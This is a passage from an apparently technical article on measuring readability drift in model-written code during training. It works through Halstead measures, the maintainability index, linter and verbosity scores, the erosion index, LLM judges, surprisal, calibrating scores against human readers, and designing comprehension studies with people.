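The line `totals[name] = totals.get(name, 0) + 1` shows how to count. SciTools leaves out closing brackets, as SciTools' *Halstead Total Operators (N1)* shows, so the line has six operators: the square bracket, the equals sign, the dot, the round bracket, the comma and the plus. It has seven operands, because "totals" and "name" each appear twice. Counting both functions this way, and treating the docstring as a comment, gives:

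| | Plain | Guarded |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct operators, η₁ | 13 | 15 |
| Distinct operands, η₂ | 7 | 9 |
| Total operators, N₁ | 17 | 33 |
| Total operands, N₂ | 14 | 25 |
| Volume | 31 · log₂ 20 = 134 | 58 · log₂ 24 = 266 |
| Difficulty | 6.5 · 2 = 13.0 | 7.5 · 2.78 = 20.8 |
| Effort | 1,742 | 5,540 |

Halstead divided effort by 18 to estimate how many seconds a person takes to write a program, which gives 97 seconds for the plain function and 308 for the guarded one. These writing times are weak evidence of how hard the functions are to read.

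The results depend heavily on the counting convention. In an example from Qt's *HalsteadMetrics*, leaving out two kinds of closing bracket reduces the distinct operators in a one-line function from 9 to 7. Radon counts from Python's syntax tree rather than raw tokens, so it will not reproduce the table above. *'Software Science' revisited* (Flater, 2018) notes that Halstead's system has drawn much scrutiny and frequent criticism.

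Halstead's measures reflect how dense expressions are, which neither complexity count does, but they don't measure nesting or the meaning of names. Replacing "ballots" with "x" throughout would change none of the numbers in the table.

### The maintainability index

In 1992, Paul Oman and Jack Hagemeister combined several of these measures into one number, the maintainability index, where higher values are better. Microsoft's Visual Studio has included it since 2007. Van Deursen (2014), in *Think Twice Before Using the “Maintainability Index”*, considers it problematic despite that success, and Radon's developers warn users to take it less seriously than the tool's other metrics.

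Radon's version is

MI = max(0, 100 · (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln L + 50 sin √(2.4 C)) / 171),

where V is Halstead volume, G is total cyclomatic complexity, L is the number of source lines, and C is the percentage of comment lines converted to radians as if it were an angle in degrees. The conversion matters. If someone entered 50 for a half-commented program without converting it, the sine would be close to −1 and the comments would cost 50 points instead of adding nearly that many.

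In the example, C includes the docstring and is a share of all lines, so it is 0% for the plain function and 35% for the guarded one, which converts to 0.611 in radians.

| Term | Plain | Guarded |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 ln V | 25.5 | 29.0 |
| 0.23 G | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 16.2 ln L | 29.0 | 41.6 |
| 50 sin √(2.4 C) | 0 | 46.8 |
| Index with the comment term | 67.7 | 85.1 |
| Index without it | 67.7 | 57.8 |

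The guarded function has twice the volume and more than twice the cyclomatic complexity of the plain one, yet it scores as far more maintainable, only because of its docstring. Without the comment term, which Visual Studio's version omits, the plain function scores about 10 points higher.

The reversal comes from the weights. On the final scale, one extra decision lowers the score by 0.13 points and doubling the source lines lowers it by 6.6, while the docstring raises it by 27.4. With volume and length held fixed, the docstring would offset about 200 extra decisions. The comment term also rises fastest at the start. Going from no comments to 1% of lines adds about 6 points, and the term peaks when comments make up about 59% of the lines.

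If training makes a model add guards and docstrings together, the index could rise throughout the run while the logic gets more tangled. The index could also fall for a model that drops its comments and simplifies its logic.

Small settings can change the ranking too. When computing the index, Radon counts multi-line strings as comments by default, although its ordinary comment count excludes them. Switching that option off would lower the guarded function's score from 85.1 to 57.8. Radon's pages also differ on whether L means source lines or logical lines, and Xu and colleagues put the comment ratio into the formula without converting it. A team should therefore publish the tool's version and settings and never compare index values from different tools. Radon's letter grades are no use here because every score above 19 gets an A.

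### Linter findings, duplication and verbosity

A linter checks code against a list of rules and reports each violation. The score is the number of violations, so its meaning depends entirely on the rules.

A simple linter might have two rules, one that flags a function without a docstring and one that flags an "if" whose only content is another "if". The plain function breaks the first rule and the guarded function breaks the second, so each has one finding. That is 16.7 findings per 100 source lines for the plain function and 7.7 for the guarded one, only because the guarded one is longer. A total can stay the same when one kind of fault replaces an unrelated one, so a team should store findings by rule.

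Linters mostly target errors and departures from a style guide, and needless code may violate neither. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, wrote 137 rules for wasteful patterns, drawing on code they had observed, on best practice and on complaints from social media. Their examples include checking for an empty list on every pass through a loop and giving a name to a value that the program uses only once. They combine these rules with a search for clones, which are passages with the same structure:

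verbosity = (lines that a rule flags or that belong to a clone) / all lines.

A line counts once even if several rules flag it, so the score runs from 0 to 1. Suppose one rule flags the guarded function's check for an empty list and another flags its directly nested "if" statements. Together they cover 4 lines, and there are no clones. The function's verbosity is then 4/20, or 0.20, compared with 0 for the plain version. Leaving the docstring out of the denominator would raise the score to 4/13, or 0.31, so adding documentation makes the same needless code look less verbose.

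Neither rule covers `if ballots is None`, which is just as redundant, because recognizing that the check is unnecessary requires knowing what the task can supply. Clone detection has a different limit: it would flag the repeated blocks in Jbara and Feitelson's 125-line function, although readers coped with that version at least as well as with the shorter ones.

### The erosion index

The scores so far describe single functions or simple totals. The *erosion index*, which Orlanski and colleagues also introduced, measures how far a program's complexity is concentrated in its most complex functions. Each function f has a *complexity mass* of c√n, where c is its cyclomatic complexity and n its number of lines. The square root keeps length from dominating. The index is

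E = Σ c_f √n_f over functions with c_f > τ, divided by Σ c_f √n_f over all functions.

The threshold τ is usually 10, following the bands in Radon. The index ranges from 0, when no function exceeds the threshold, to 1, when every function with any mass does. Chapados and colleagues count only nonblank, noncomment lines and leave out test code. When a model edits an existing project, they report the change in the index from the starting code, since most of the final code is not the model's.

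The index is useful for detecting lost helper functions. Suppose an early checkpoint solves a task with a main function (c = 6, n = 25) and two helpers (c = 4, n = 9 each). The masses are 30, 12 and 12, and E is 0 because no function exceeds 10. A later checkpoint writes the same logic as one function with c = 12 and n = 36, and E rises to 1. Total cyclomatic complexity falls from 14 to 12 because each helper had added 1 for its own starting point, so a team tracking only that total would see an improvement.

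Extra guards can move the index in the wrong direction. For example, a program might contain the large function, which has a mass of 72, and `count_votes`. The plain version of `count_votes` has a mass of 3√6, or about 7.3, and the guarded version has a mass of 7√13, or about 25.2.

- With the plain version, E = 72 / (72 + 7.3) = 0.91.
- With the guarded version, E = 72 / (72 + 25.2) = 0.74.

The program has become more complex, but the ratio falls because the new complexity is below the threshold and adds only to the denominator. Reports should therefore give the numerator and denominator alongside the ratio. Splitting a large function into smaller ones also lowers the ratio, even if the control flow is no simpler.

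Many benchmark tasks call for a single function, so E can only be 0 or 1 for those tasks. E suits programs with many functions, such as those that coding agents build over a long session.

### Scores for names

None of the formulas above accounts for the characters that make up a name. Xu and colleagues extract variable and function names from Python's syntax tree, record each name's length, and sort the names by form, such as single letters, names that end in digits, and snake_case, in which underscores join lower-case words. To keep large projects from dominating the results, they average within each file, then within each project, and then across projects.

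Both versions of `count_votes` use the variables "ballots", "totals" and "name", with a mean length of 5.7 characters, so these scores show no difference. They would change if a model began to use names like "b", "t2" and "n". Some single-letter names are fine, however, such as "i" for a loop counter.

### Models trained on readability ratings

Researchers can fit a readability score's weights to human judgments instead of choosing them by hand. Raymond Buse and Westley Weimer asked 121 computer science students to rate 100 Java snippets on a five-point scale. The snippets averaged about ten lines, and Buse and Weimer had removed context and algorithmic difficulty so that the ratings would reflect the surface of the text. De Silva and colleagues describe the data and the models that followed.

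Their model takes structural features, such as counts of loops, operators and blank lines, and classifies a snippet as readable or not. A logistic classifier is one common way to do this:

P(readable) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), with z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is a feature, and training sets the weights w to reproduce the ratings as closely as possible. Later models by Simone Scalabrino and colleagues add features based on wording, including how readable the comments are and how coherent a snippet's text is.

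Without the fitted weights, a reader can work out the features that go into such a score by hand, but not the score itself. The two versions of `count_votes` both have one loop and no blank lines, while the guarded version has more operators and far more text. Whether it scores as more or less readable depends on how the students' ratings related to those features. Both versions are in Python, so a model fitted only to Java code would be extrapolating.

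Scalabrino and colleagues also trained models on comprehension results, using the 440 measurements from students and professionals described earlier. Those models take a reader's experience as an input and predict, for example, whether that reader will understand a method. De Silva and colleagues' models instead take two snippets and predict which is easier to understand, or that the two are about equal, which suits a matched comparison.

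### Where the scores disagree

| Score | Plain | Guarded | Version that looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source lines | 6 | 13 | Plain |
| Comment density, with docstrings | 0% | 35% | Guarded |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 3 | 7 | Plain |
| Cognitive complexity | 3 | 12 | Plain |
| Halstead effort | 1,742 | 5,540 | Plain |
| Maintainability index, with comments | 67.7 | 85.1 | Guarded |
| Maintainability index, without comments | 67.7 | 57.8 | Plain |
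| Findings from the two-rule linter | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Findings per 100 source lines | 16.7 | 7.7 | Guarded |
| Verbosity | 0 | 0.20 | Plain |
| Erosion index | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Mean length of variable names | 5.7 | 5.7 | Neither |

The guarded version scores better only on metrics that reward documentation or divide by length. That may be partly fair, because a docstring can help a reader, but you can't tell from a single score that combines documentation with branching which of them changed.

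The scores in the table don't measure whether names and docstrings are accurate. If the plain function called its dictionary "averages" instead of "totals", the name would mislead readers, but the complexity scores would stay the same and the mean name length would rise to 6.3, which looks like an improvement. A docstring that described a different function would score the same as an accurate one.

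Complexity scores also miss the difficulty of understanding unfamiliar algorithms. The Boyer–Moore majority vote algorithm finds the candidate with more than half the votes, if there is one, using a single loop, one stored name and one counter. If the counter is at zero, the name on the next ballot replaces the stored name. The counter then goes up if the ballot matches the stored name and down if it doesn't. A direct implementation has a cyclomatic complexity of 4, but most people seeing it for the first time will still wonder why it works, and the code doesn't contain the short proof that explains it.

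### Scores to record during a training run

A small set of raw counts is more informative than any composite score. A team should store these counts for every function in each program so that it can calculate totals and ratios later.

| Possible change | Scores to record | What it would look like on matched tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra guards | Decision points, cognitive complexity, and "if" blocks that only return, raise an error or skip an item | All of them rise |
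| Lost helper functions | Number of functions, length of the longest function, and the erosion index with its numerator and denominator | Fewer and longer functions, with a similar number of decision points |
| Vanished comments | Comment lines and docstring lines, separately | Either count falls while source lines hold steady |
| Poorer names | Share of single-letter and digit-suffixed names, and mean name length | The share rises or the length falls |
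| Padding and copying | Source lines, flagged lines and clone lines | Lines of any kind rise without new decisions |

The number of decision points is the total cyclomatic complexity minus the number of functions. In the example of the lost helpers, that is 14 − 3 = 11 before and 12 − 1 = 11 after, so merging or splitting functions doesn't change the count. The count is therefore a sensible main metric for a team mainly concerned with redundant checks. A team that cares more about how agents organise large programs might choose the erosion index instead.

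Counting guard-like "if" blocks takes a short custom script. In the guarded function, the script would find the two checks at the top but miss the one inside the loop, which wraps the useful code instead of leaving early. It would also count guards that the program needs. To separate these from unnecessary ones, a team can delete guards and rerun the tests, as suggested earlier, on a random sample of programs.

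The maintainability index is worth computing only for comparison with published results, preferably in the version without the comment term. Halstead's measures and a learned readability score can go in the exploratory part of the analysis, where a surprising change in the scores is a reason to read the programs.

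## Checking whether the scores predict human understanding

A rise in a complexity score is evidence of readability drift only if people find high-scoring code harder to understand. This is a question of *construct validity*, the degree to which a score measures what it is meant to measure. Researchers test it by having people read code and comparing the readers' results with the score. They usually report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two quantities have no consistent relation.

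### Correlations with human measures

Scalabrino and colleagues, whose 440 measurements were mentioned earlier, tested 121 metrics on 50 Java methods with 50 students and 13 professional developers. The metrics covered the code, its documentation and the reader's background. According to Muñoz Barón and colleagues, none captured understandability well. Only one metric correlated with reading time, at 0.11, and only eight correlated with readers' ratings, the strongest at −0.13. A larger sample gave the same result, although models that combined several metrics did somewhat better. Trockman and colleagues later reanalysed the data with different statistical methods and found small but significant correlations between features of the code and understandability. They thought a useful combined metric was possible but would need more data.

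Muñoz Barón and colleagues got stronger results for cognitive complexity, the score that penalises nesting. They collected ten data sets, including Scalabrino's, containing 427 snippets and about 24,000 human evaluations in total. For each data set, they averaged the human results for each snippet and correlated those averages with the score. They pooled the correlations using a method that allows the true correlation to differ between studies.

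| Human measure | Data sets | Snippets | Pooled correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Correctness | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Ratings of ease | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Time and errors combined | 6 | 269 | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |
| Brain activity | 1 | 12 | 0.00 | −0.20 to 0.20 |

A valid score should correlate positively with time and with the combined measure, and negatively with the rest. The score correlates most strongly with time and barely with correctness. The researchers suggest that readers keep working on difficult code until they are confident of their answers, so the difficulty mainly affects how long they take. A rise in cognitive complexity is therefore better evidence that people will read the code more slowly than that they will misunderstand it more. The brain-activity result comes from 16 students in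 a scanner and is weak evidence either way.

Averaging over readers also makes these correlations higher than they would be for individuals. Suppose a metric correlates at 0.5 with the true difficulty of a snippet, and differences between readers account for 80% of the variation in individual reading times. The metric would correlate at 0.5 × √0.2 = 0.22 with individual reading times, but at about 0.42 with averages over nine readers. The higher figure is more relevant to drift, which is also an average, but a score that predicts averages may still poorly predict how hard one reviewer will find one program.

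Whether a score predicts understanding also depends on the task. Muñoz Barón and colleagues describe a study by Kasto and colleagues of a first-year programming exam. In that study, cyclomatic complexity and nesting correlated with students' marks when they had to trace a program's output by hand, but not when they had to explain in plain English what the code did.

A metric can also correlate with understanding without improving predictions that already use other features. Formal verifiers try to prove that a program is free of certain errors, such as reading past the end of an array, and they sometimes warn about safe code because they cannot prove it safe. Feldman and colleagues found that these false warnings were more common in code that people found hard, with a correlation of 0.23 across 211 Java methods. De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2026), in *Verifier Warnings Do Not Improve Comprehensibility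 Prediction*, added the number of warnings to six kinds of prediction model that already used 84 features of the code and some facts about the reader. Of the 30 combinations of model and human measure they tested, at most 13 improved, mostly by amounts too small to be statistically significant. The largest gain was 0.042 in F1, an accuracy score that runs from 0 to 1. Presumably the warnings mostly repeated information already in the simpler features. A team considering a new metric should therefore test whether it improves on a line count.

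### Predicting which of two programs is easier

Measuring drift means comparing pieces of code, and De Silva and colleagues found that models predict which of two snippets is easier to understand much more reliably than they predict how hard a single one is.

One of their tests used the questions that Scalabrino's readers answered about each method. A random forest, a standard type of prediction model, predicted whether readers had done well or badly on a method overall. Its F1 score was 0.645, hardly better than the 0.629 for always guessing "badly". When the same kind of model predicted which of two methods readers had understood better, or whether they had understood both equally well, it scored 0.841, against 0.440 for the best naive guess. Across all their tests on averaged results, 48% of the models that predicted absolute difficulty beat the naive guess, compared with 96.8% of those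 that compared two snippets. Predictions for individual readers were less consistent, and the comparison models did better in 48 of 70 combinations of model and measure.

The comparison models had only 1,225 distinct comparisons, because the 2,500 pairs come from 50 methods and include each pair in both orders, as well as each method paired with itself. These comparisons also overlap heavily. The two methods in a pair did different jobs, while two checkpoints' programs for the same task probably differ in smaller ways, such as an extra guard. A model that can distinguish methods with different jobs may not notice such small differences.

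### Showing people a score changes their ratings

Ratings are the easiest human measure to collect, but a displayed metric can distort them. In *The Mind Is a Powerful Place*, Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues (2020) gave 43 master's students the same three Java methods, all with a cognitive complexity of 19. For each method, the students worked out what it returned for five inputs and what its documentation said it should return, then rated its difficulty from 0 (very easy) to 10 (very hard).

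Students saw an invented "understandability" value next to the code, on the same scale as their own ratings. One group saw a 4 for every method and the other saw an 8. The first group's ratings for the three methods added up to 15.4 out of 30 on average, and the second group's to 20.8, a gap of 1.29 standard deviations. Both groups averaged 0.37 on a combined measure of speed and correctness. But the sample was small, so a moderate effect on performance is still possible, up to 0.6 standard deviations in either direction.

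The students had reason to trust the metric, because the experimenters had demonstrated it on an easy method and a hard one, and told anyone who asked that experts had developed it. Developers may trust the scores in their own tools in the same way. If raters can see a metric's scores, their ratings will partly reflect those scores, making the metric appear more valid than it is. Anyone collecting ratings should hide every score, and it makes sense to also hide which checkpoint wrote the code.

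### What a weak correlation means for drift

Suppose a metric correlates with a human outcome at r = 0.3, about the strength of the pooled result for ratings. If we measure both in standard deviations, the best linear prediction is

predicted change in the human outcome = r × change in the metric.

A rise of 0.5 standard deviations in the metric then predicts a change of only 0.15 standard deviations in the outcome. An experiment with two separate groups would need about 700 measurements in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

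The same correlation can be expressed in terms of pairs. If both quantities follow a bell curve and we pick two programs at random, the chance that the one with the worse score is also the harder one is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

This gives 60% for a correlation of 0.3, compared with 50% for a coin toss. It gives 68% for 0.54, the pooled result for time, and 54% for 0.13, the size of the result for correctness.

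The size of a standard deviation also depends on the code in the study. In the ten data sets that Muñoz Barón and colleagues used, the standard deviation of cognitive complexity ranged from 1.33 to 8.53. A rise of three points is therefore 2.3 standard deviations in the least varied data set and 0.35 in the most varied. With r = 0.3, the predicted human change would be 0.68 standard deviations in the first and 0.11 in the second. A report that converts a metric shift into a human effect should name the data set it used.

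#### Why the relation may not hold for model-written code

These calculations assume that a relation found in human-written snippets also holds for a model's programs. It may not, because the validation studies compared snippets that did different tasks. Complicated tasks tend to need both more branches and more thought, so code with more branches would be harder to understand on average even if the branches themselves did little harm. A matched comparison keeps the task the same, so if training adds only routine guards, the score may rise with little effect on readers, much as Jbara and Feitelson's readers coped with 125 lines of repetitive code.

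Most of the snippets were also very simple. The guarded version of `count_votes` in the previous section has a cognitive complexity of 12, which is higher than that of any snippet in seven of the ten data sets. None of the data sets included Python code.

Model-written code may also be hard to read for different reasons than human-written code. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) found that model-written code was broadly as readable but had a different pattern of readability problems. A score weighted for the usual faults of human programmers could therefore misjudge it. A study by Sergeyuk and colleagues provides some direct evidence of this. People rated AI-generated Java snippets, and existing readability models correlated poorly with their ratings, as De Silva and colleagues report in their verifier paper.

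Scores can also be high for code that people cannot read. *Back to the Future* (Wang and Barr, 2026) gives the example of a very short program that works out the day of the week using a table of month offsets hidden in a string of characters. Five developers all gave it the lowest possible rating, but four established readability models placed it between the 74th and 92nd percentiles of the study's 1,100 code samples. If training led a model to use more dense tricks like this, those scores could improve.

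### Language models as judges

A team can also ask a language model to rate each program. This is cheap, and unlike a complexity formula's scores, the model's ratings can reflect names and comments. Wang and Barr compared ratings from two such models with human ratings from six data sets, using *Spearman's ρ*, a correlation between rankings. They also tested a 2011 formula by Posnett and colleagues and their own new model. Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues (2026) write in *Revisiting code readability improvement with LLMs* that Posnett's formula uses only Halstead volume, entropy and lines of code.

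| Data set | Samples | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Posnett's formula | Wang and Barr's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBJP | 17 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Buse | 100 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Scalabrino | 200 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Dorn | 360 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Schnappinger | 304 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| JetBrains | 119 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
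| Average | | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.64 |

On average, GPT-6.1 Sol's scores agreed with people's ratings about as well as a formula that counts tokens and lines. Agreement was strongest on the smallest data set, which has 17 programs and two raters, and weakest on the Buse ratings, where each score is an average over 121 students. GPT-6.1 Sol gave 18 out of 20 to one Buse snippet, a few dense lines that open a pop-up menu, even though its response listed a one-letter name, unexplained true-or-false arguments and a very long line as problems. The snippet's average student rating was at about the 15th percentile.

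The judges were far better at noticing when code had been made worse. Wang and Barr took 200 classes from well-known Java and Python projects and changed each one in 13 ways meant to make it harder to read, for example by shortening names or inserting branches that could never run. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the changed version a lower score in 95.5% of the Java cases and 92.7% of the Python cases. Like a matched comparison, this test used two versions of the same program. But the changes were deliberately obvious, and the researchers assumed that each one made the code less readable instead of asking people to rate the results.

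Judges may also respond more to how clear code looks than to whether people understand it. De Silva and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which of two methods an average software engineer would find easier. Both models beat the naive guess at predicting which method readers *said* they understood, but did worse than the naive guess at predicting which was less deceptive, meaning that fewer readers claimed to understand it and then got a question wrong. When the two measures disagreed, the models chose the more deceptive method in about two-thirds of pairs with the methods in one order and three-quarters with the order reversed. A judge like this is better suited to measuring readability than comprehensibility, and it could miss code that looks clear but misleads, which is the code that matters most in review.

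The models also tended to predict differences where people showed almost none. GPT-5.4 beat the naive guess by 42% at predicting claimed understanding when any difference between two averages counted. When De Silva and colleagues treated gaps of up to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1 as ties, it did 56% worse than the naive guess. The prompt had not specified how small a gap should count as a tie. Most pairs in a drift study may be close to ties, so the prompt should define "about equal" and the team should check how often the judge gives that answer.

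A judge can also give the same code different scores on different runs. In *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025), between 9.37% and 14.58% of executions showed some variation in the score. Averaging several runs reduces the effect of this variation but doesn't correct a consistent bias. A team should use one fixed version of the judge for every checkpoint, because otherwise a change in the judge could be mistaken for drift in readability.

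### Frozen models as readers

Researchers can measure how much difficulty a model has with a program instead of asking for an opinion. They keep the model's weights frozen, so any change in the results must come from the programs.

One such measure is *surprisal*, which is high when a model did not expect the next piece of text. For a token t with the preceding text as context,

surprisal = −log₂ P(t | context).

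A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand has about 10 bits. Wang and Barr divide a text's total surprisal by its length in bytes so that models that split text into tokens differently can be compared. When they changed only the name of one variable in a method, surprisal was lowest for suitable names and rose from vague to misleading to obfuscated names. Surprisal can therefore detect bad names that scores based on name length miss.

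They measure surprisal separately for names, literal values, assigned values and declarations because, in earlier work, average surprisal over a whole class had predicted judgments of maintainability less well than a line count. Their model uses five surprisal features, two measures of how related the program's parts are, and four simple counts. They fitted it to five data sets and tested it on the sixth, getting an average correlation of 0.64. However, they chose the features using all six, so the test data were not completely new.

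Surprisal per byte can be a misleading measure of drift. A standard check for an empty list is easy to predict, so a program full of such checks may have lower surprisal per byte than one without them. Total surprisal would still rise as code is added, which is a reason to record both.

Another approach is to give a frozen, fairly weak model a program and an input and ask what the program will output. The score is the share of answers that match the real output. This resembles the tracing questions in human studies, and the answers are easy to check. A strong model might get nearly everything right for both checkpoints, which would hide any difference between them. There seems to be little evidence on whether the programs a weak model gets wrong are the ones people get wrong.

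In De Silva and colleagues' closest test of this question, two language models predicted human understanding poorly. The models answered the same questions about Scalabrino's methods as the human readers had, and the researchers used their answers to predict whether people had done well or badly on each method. GPT-5.4 scored 0.134 in F1 and the Qwen model 0.140. Readers did badly on 37 of the 50 methods, so a model that answered every question correctly, and so predicted that people had done well on every method, would score 0.11. The low scores suggest that both models could mostly answer questions that people got wrong, even though the prompt told them to act as an average developer.

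Zeng, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Readability-Robust Code Summarization via Meta Curriculum Learning*, show the same problem in a different way. They asked three related 32-billion-parameter models to summarise code in one line, then made the code less readable and asked again. They scored each summary by how similar its meaning was to the original documentation, with 100 being a perfect match.

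| Code | Base model | Instruction-tuned model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated more readable | 38.4 | 60.4 | 49.0 |
| Rated less readable | 23.2 | 42.1 | 44.2 |
| Original Python functions | 26.5 | 61.7 | 60.8 |
| The same, with dead code added | 20.2 | 54.8 | 57.8 |
| The same, with meaningless names | 13.7 | 49.7 | 51.4 |

The reasoning model, QwQ-32B, varied least. Its score was 4.8 points lower on the less readable code than on the more readable code, while the instruction-tuned model's was 18.2 points lower. Dead code, which is the closest of these changes to a redundant guard, lowered the reasoning model's score by 3.0 points and the instruction-tuned model's by 6.8. The reasoning model still scored well below the instruction-tuned model on the more readable code. But if a model can work out what code does without help from its names and layout, its score will barely change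 when those get worse, whereas a human reviewer may depend on them heavily. A team that used a strong reasoning model to look for drift could therefore find none while people were struggling to read the code.

A weaker model isn't necessarily a better substitute for a human reader. The base model's scores fell steeply, but it was already poor at writing summaries. Zeng and colleagues did not test people on the same code, so we can't tell which model's decline is closest to a human reader's.

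### Calibrating a score on the model's own programs

A team can avoid most of these problems by having people read a sample of the programs being compared and checking how well the score predicts their results. The team first draws tasks at random from those that both checkpoints solve, then picks one passing program from each checkpoint for every task. Readers see the programs exactly as the models wrote them, without scores or checkpoint names, and nobody reads both programs for the same task. Time and correctness are the most useful outcomes, for the reasons above, and the next section covers how to measure them.

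If the study also collects ratings, the team should check that the raters agree before it tries to predict what they think. Krippendorff's α does this by comparing the disagreement between raters with the amount expected by chance:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / chance disagreement.

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) treats an α of 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial. If α is close to zero, the ratings are too inconsistent to test the score against, and the team needs clearer instructions or more raters.

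The team then fits a line to the differences between checkpoints. For task i, let mᵢ be the change in the metric and hᵢ the change in the human outcome, such as the percentage change in reading time:

hᵢ = a + b·mᵢ + error.

The slope b is the change in the human measure for each extra point on the metric. The intercept a is the average change in the human measure when the metric stays the same, so it shows drift that the metric misses. If training made names vaguer in every program, cognitive complexity would not change, but a would be above zero.

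Programs from two checkpoints may differ too little to estimate the slope b well. The team can add other pairs, such as a program and a copy without its redundant guards, and use them only to estimate b. If a language model writes the copies, someone has to rerun the tests, because Vitale and colleagues found that models changed a program's behaviour in 11.4% to 16.2% of their attempts to make code more readable.

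A sample of this size is too small for a model with dozens of metrics. For a handful, ridge regression is a reasonable choice because it reduces overfitting by shrinking the weights towards zero. Wang and Barr used it for their 11 features and checked that each weight had the sign they expected. An unexpected sign, such as one implying that deeper nesting makes code easier to read, often means that two metrics overlap or that the sample is too small.

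The calibrated score then has to predict results for tasks that weren't used to fit it, and related tasks should all be in either the fitting set or the test set. Vitale and colleagues show that accuracy can look too high otherwise. An earlier study had trained a model on developers' readability edits and reported that it reproduced 21% of unseen edits exactly, but edits from the same project had appeared in both the training and test data. When Vitale and colleagues separated the projects, and also moved from short blocks to whole methods, much larger models reproduced 1.4% at best. The calibrated score should also predict results on the new tasks better than two simple baselines, a line count and a prediction that every pair shows the average change.

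Once the score passes, the team can use it to extend the human results to all the matched tasks:

estimated change = average prediction for all tasks + average error on the tasks people read.

Suppose both checkpoints solve 1,000 tasks and people read the programs for 150 of them. The score predicts that reading time rises by an average of 4% across all 1,000 tasks and 3% across the 150, but the readers took 9% longer. Adding the prediction error on the 150 tasks to the prediction for all 1,000 gives an estimate of 4 + (9 − 3) = 10%. The error must be measured on tasks not used for fitting, because a fitted line's errors on its own data average zero by construction.

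The correlation r between predicted and actual changes on held-out tasks also determines how much a score helps. When the scored set is much larger than the set people read, using the score reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction r². At r = 0.3 the reduction is 9%, about the same as having people read 10% more tasks. At r = 0.7 it is 49%, about the same as doubling the number of tasks people read. A weakly correlated score can therefore help decide which programs to inspect, but it will not replace many readers.

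The calibration applies only to the checkpoints and kinds of task in the sample. A later checkpoint may write code differently, so the team should have people read a few dozen of its programs and check that the prediction errors still average about zero. This check matters most if training has started to reward the score itself.

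## Measuring comprehension and review time with people

To find out whether people understand a program, researchers have to give them a task that involves it. Five tasks would suit a comparison of two checkpoints.

| Task | What the reader does | Measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Says how easy the code is to read | Score on a scale | Readers can be wrong about what they understand |
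| Predicting output | Works out what the code returns for given inputs | Correct predictions, time | Readers can trace each line without seeing the purpose |
| Finding an inserted fault | Marks the places that someone has altered | Faults found, wrong marks, time | Some faults stand out without any understanding |
| Modifying the code | Fixes a bug or adds a feature | Tests passed, time | Slow, and depends on skill at writing code |
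| Judging correctness | Accepts or rejects the program, often within a time limit | False positive rate, confidence | Depends on which faults the programs contain |

### What each task measures

Ratings are quick to collect, but the question often mixes readability with ease of understanding. In *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021), Feitelson points to experiments that asked people to rate "readability" and then defined it as how easy the code is to understand. He also warns that participants may be lazy, so researchers should avoid tasks that people can complete mechanically. Modification tasks are vulnerable to this because someone asked to handle one more input can often add an "if" at the top of a function without reading the rest.

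Output prediction is harder to fake. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) used it with 32 students who had taken one introductory programming course. For each of five problems, the students first read a description of a function and predicted what it should return for three inputs. They then saw code written by the model Code Llama and predicted what the code would actually return for the same inputs. Half of the programs were wrong.

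One problem asked for a function that reverses each word in a list and then sorts the list. A faulty version reversed the words again after sorting. Given "cat" and "dog", the correct function returns "god" and "tac", while the faulty one returns "dog" and "cat". A student who assumes that the code works will predict "god" and "tac" for both. Of the 32 students, 29 made this kind of mistake at least once, giving the same answer for the code as for the description when the code returned something else. The researchers had told them to expect bugs. If every program in a study is correct, readers who assume that the code works get full marks without reading it.

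The students predicted all three outputs correctly for 32.5% of the programs, compared with 59% of the descriptions. The study had no human-written code for comparison, so it doesn't show that model-written code is unusually hard to read. More than half of the students mentioned Python features they didn't know, such as list comprehensions, and the researchers describe that code as mostly short and idiomatic. Professionals might well prefer it to a beginner's loop. If training made a model's code more idiomatic, a study with beginners could find that it had become harder to understand, while a study with professionals could find the opposite.

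Output prediction can also underestimate understanding. Half of the students described cases where they thought the code was wrong but couldn't work out what it would return, and a reviewer in that position understands enough to reject the program.

Judging correctness comes closest to code review. Its main measure is the *false positive rate*, the share of incorrect programs that reviewers accept as correct. Wen and colleagues used it to compare a model before and after RLHF, in a study covered in the next section. Researchers also need to measure how often reviewers accept correct programs. In an invented example, reviewers accept 30% of the incorrect programs from an early checkpoint and 40% from a later one, so more bugs get through. If they also accept more of the correct programs, say 86% instead of 80%, the later code may just look more trustworthy. If they still accept 80% of the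 correct programs, they have become worse at telling correct from incorrect, which is stronger evidence that the code is harder to understand.

Asking reviewers how confident they are helps show how much damage a wrong judgement would do. A reviewer who accepts a faulty program but has doubts might ask a colleague to look at it, while a confident reviewer probably won't.

Any task with several questions also needs a pass mark, and the choice can greatly change the result. In the data on Java methods that De Silva and colleagues reused, readers answered all three questions correctly in 77 of 440 cases and at least two in 215. The share of cases counted as "understood" is therefore 17.5% or 48.9%, depending on the pass mark. It is safer to analyse the number of correct answers, or to fix the pass mark before collecting data.

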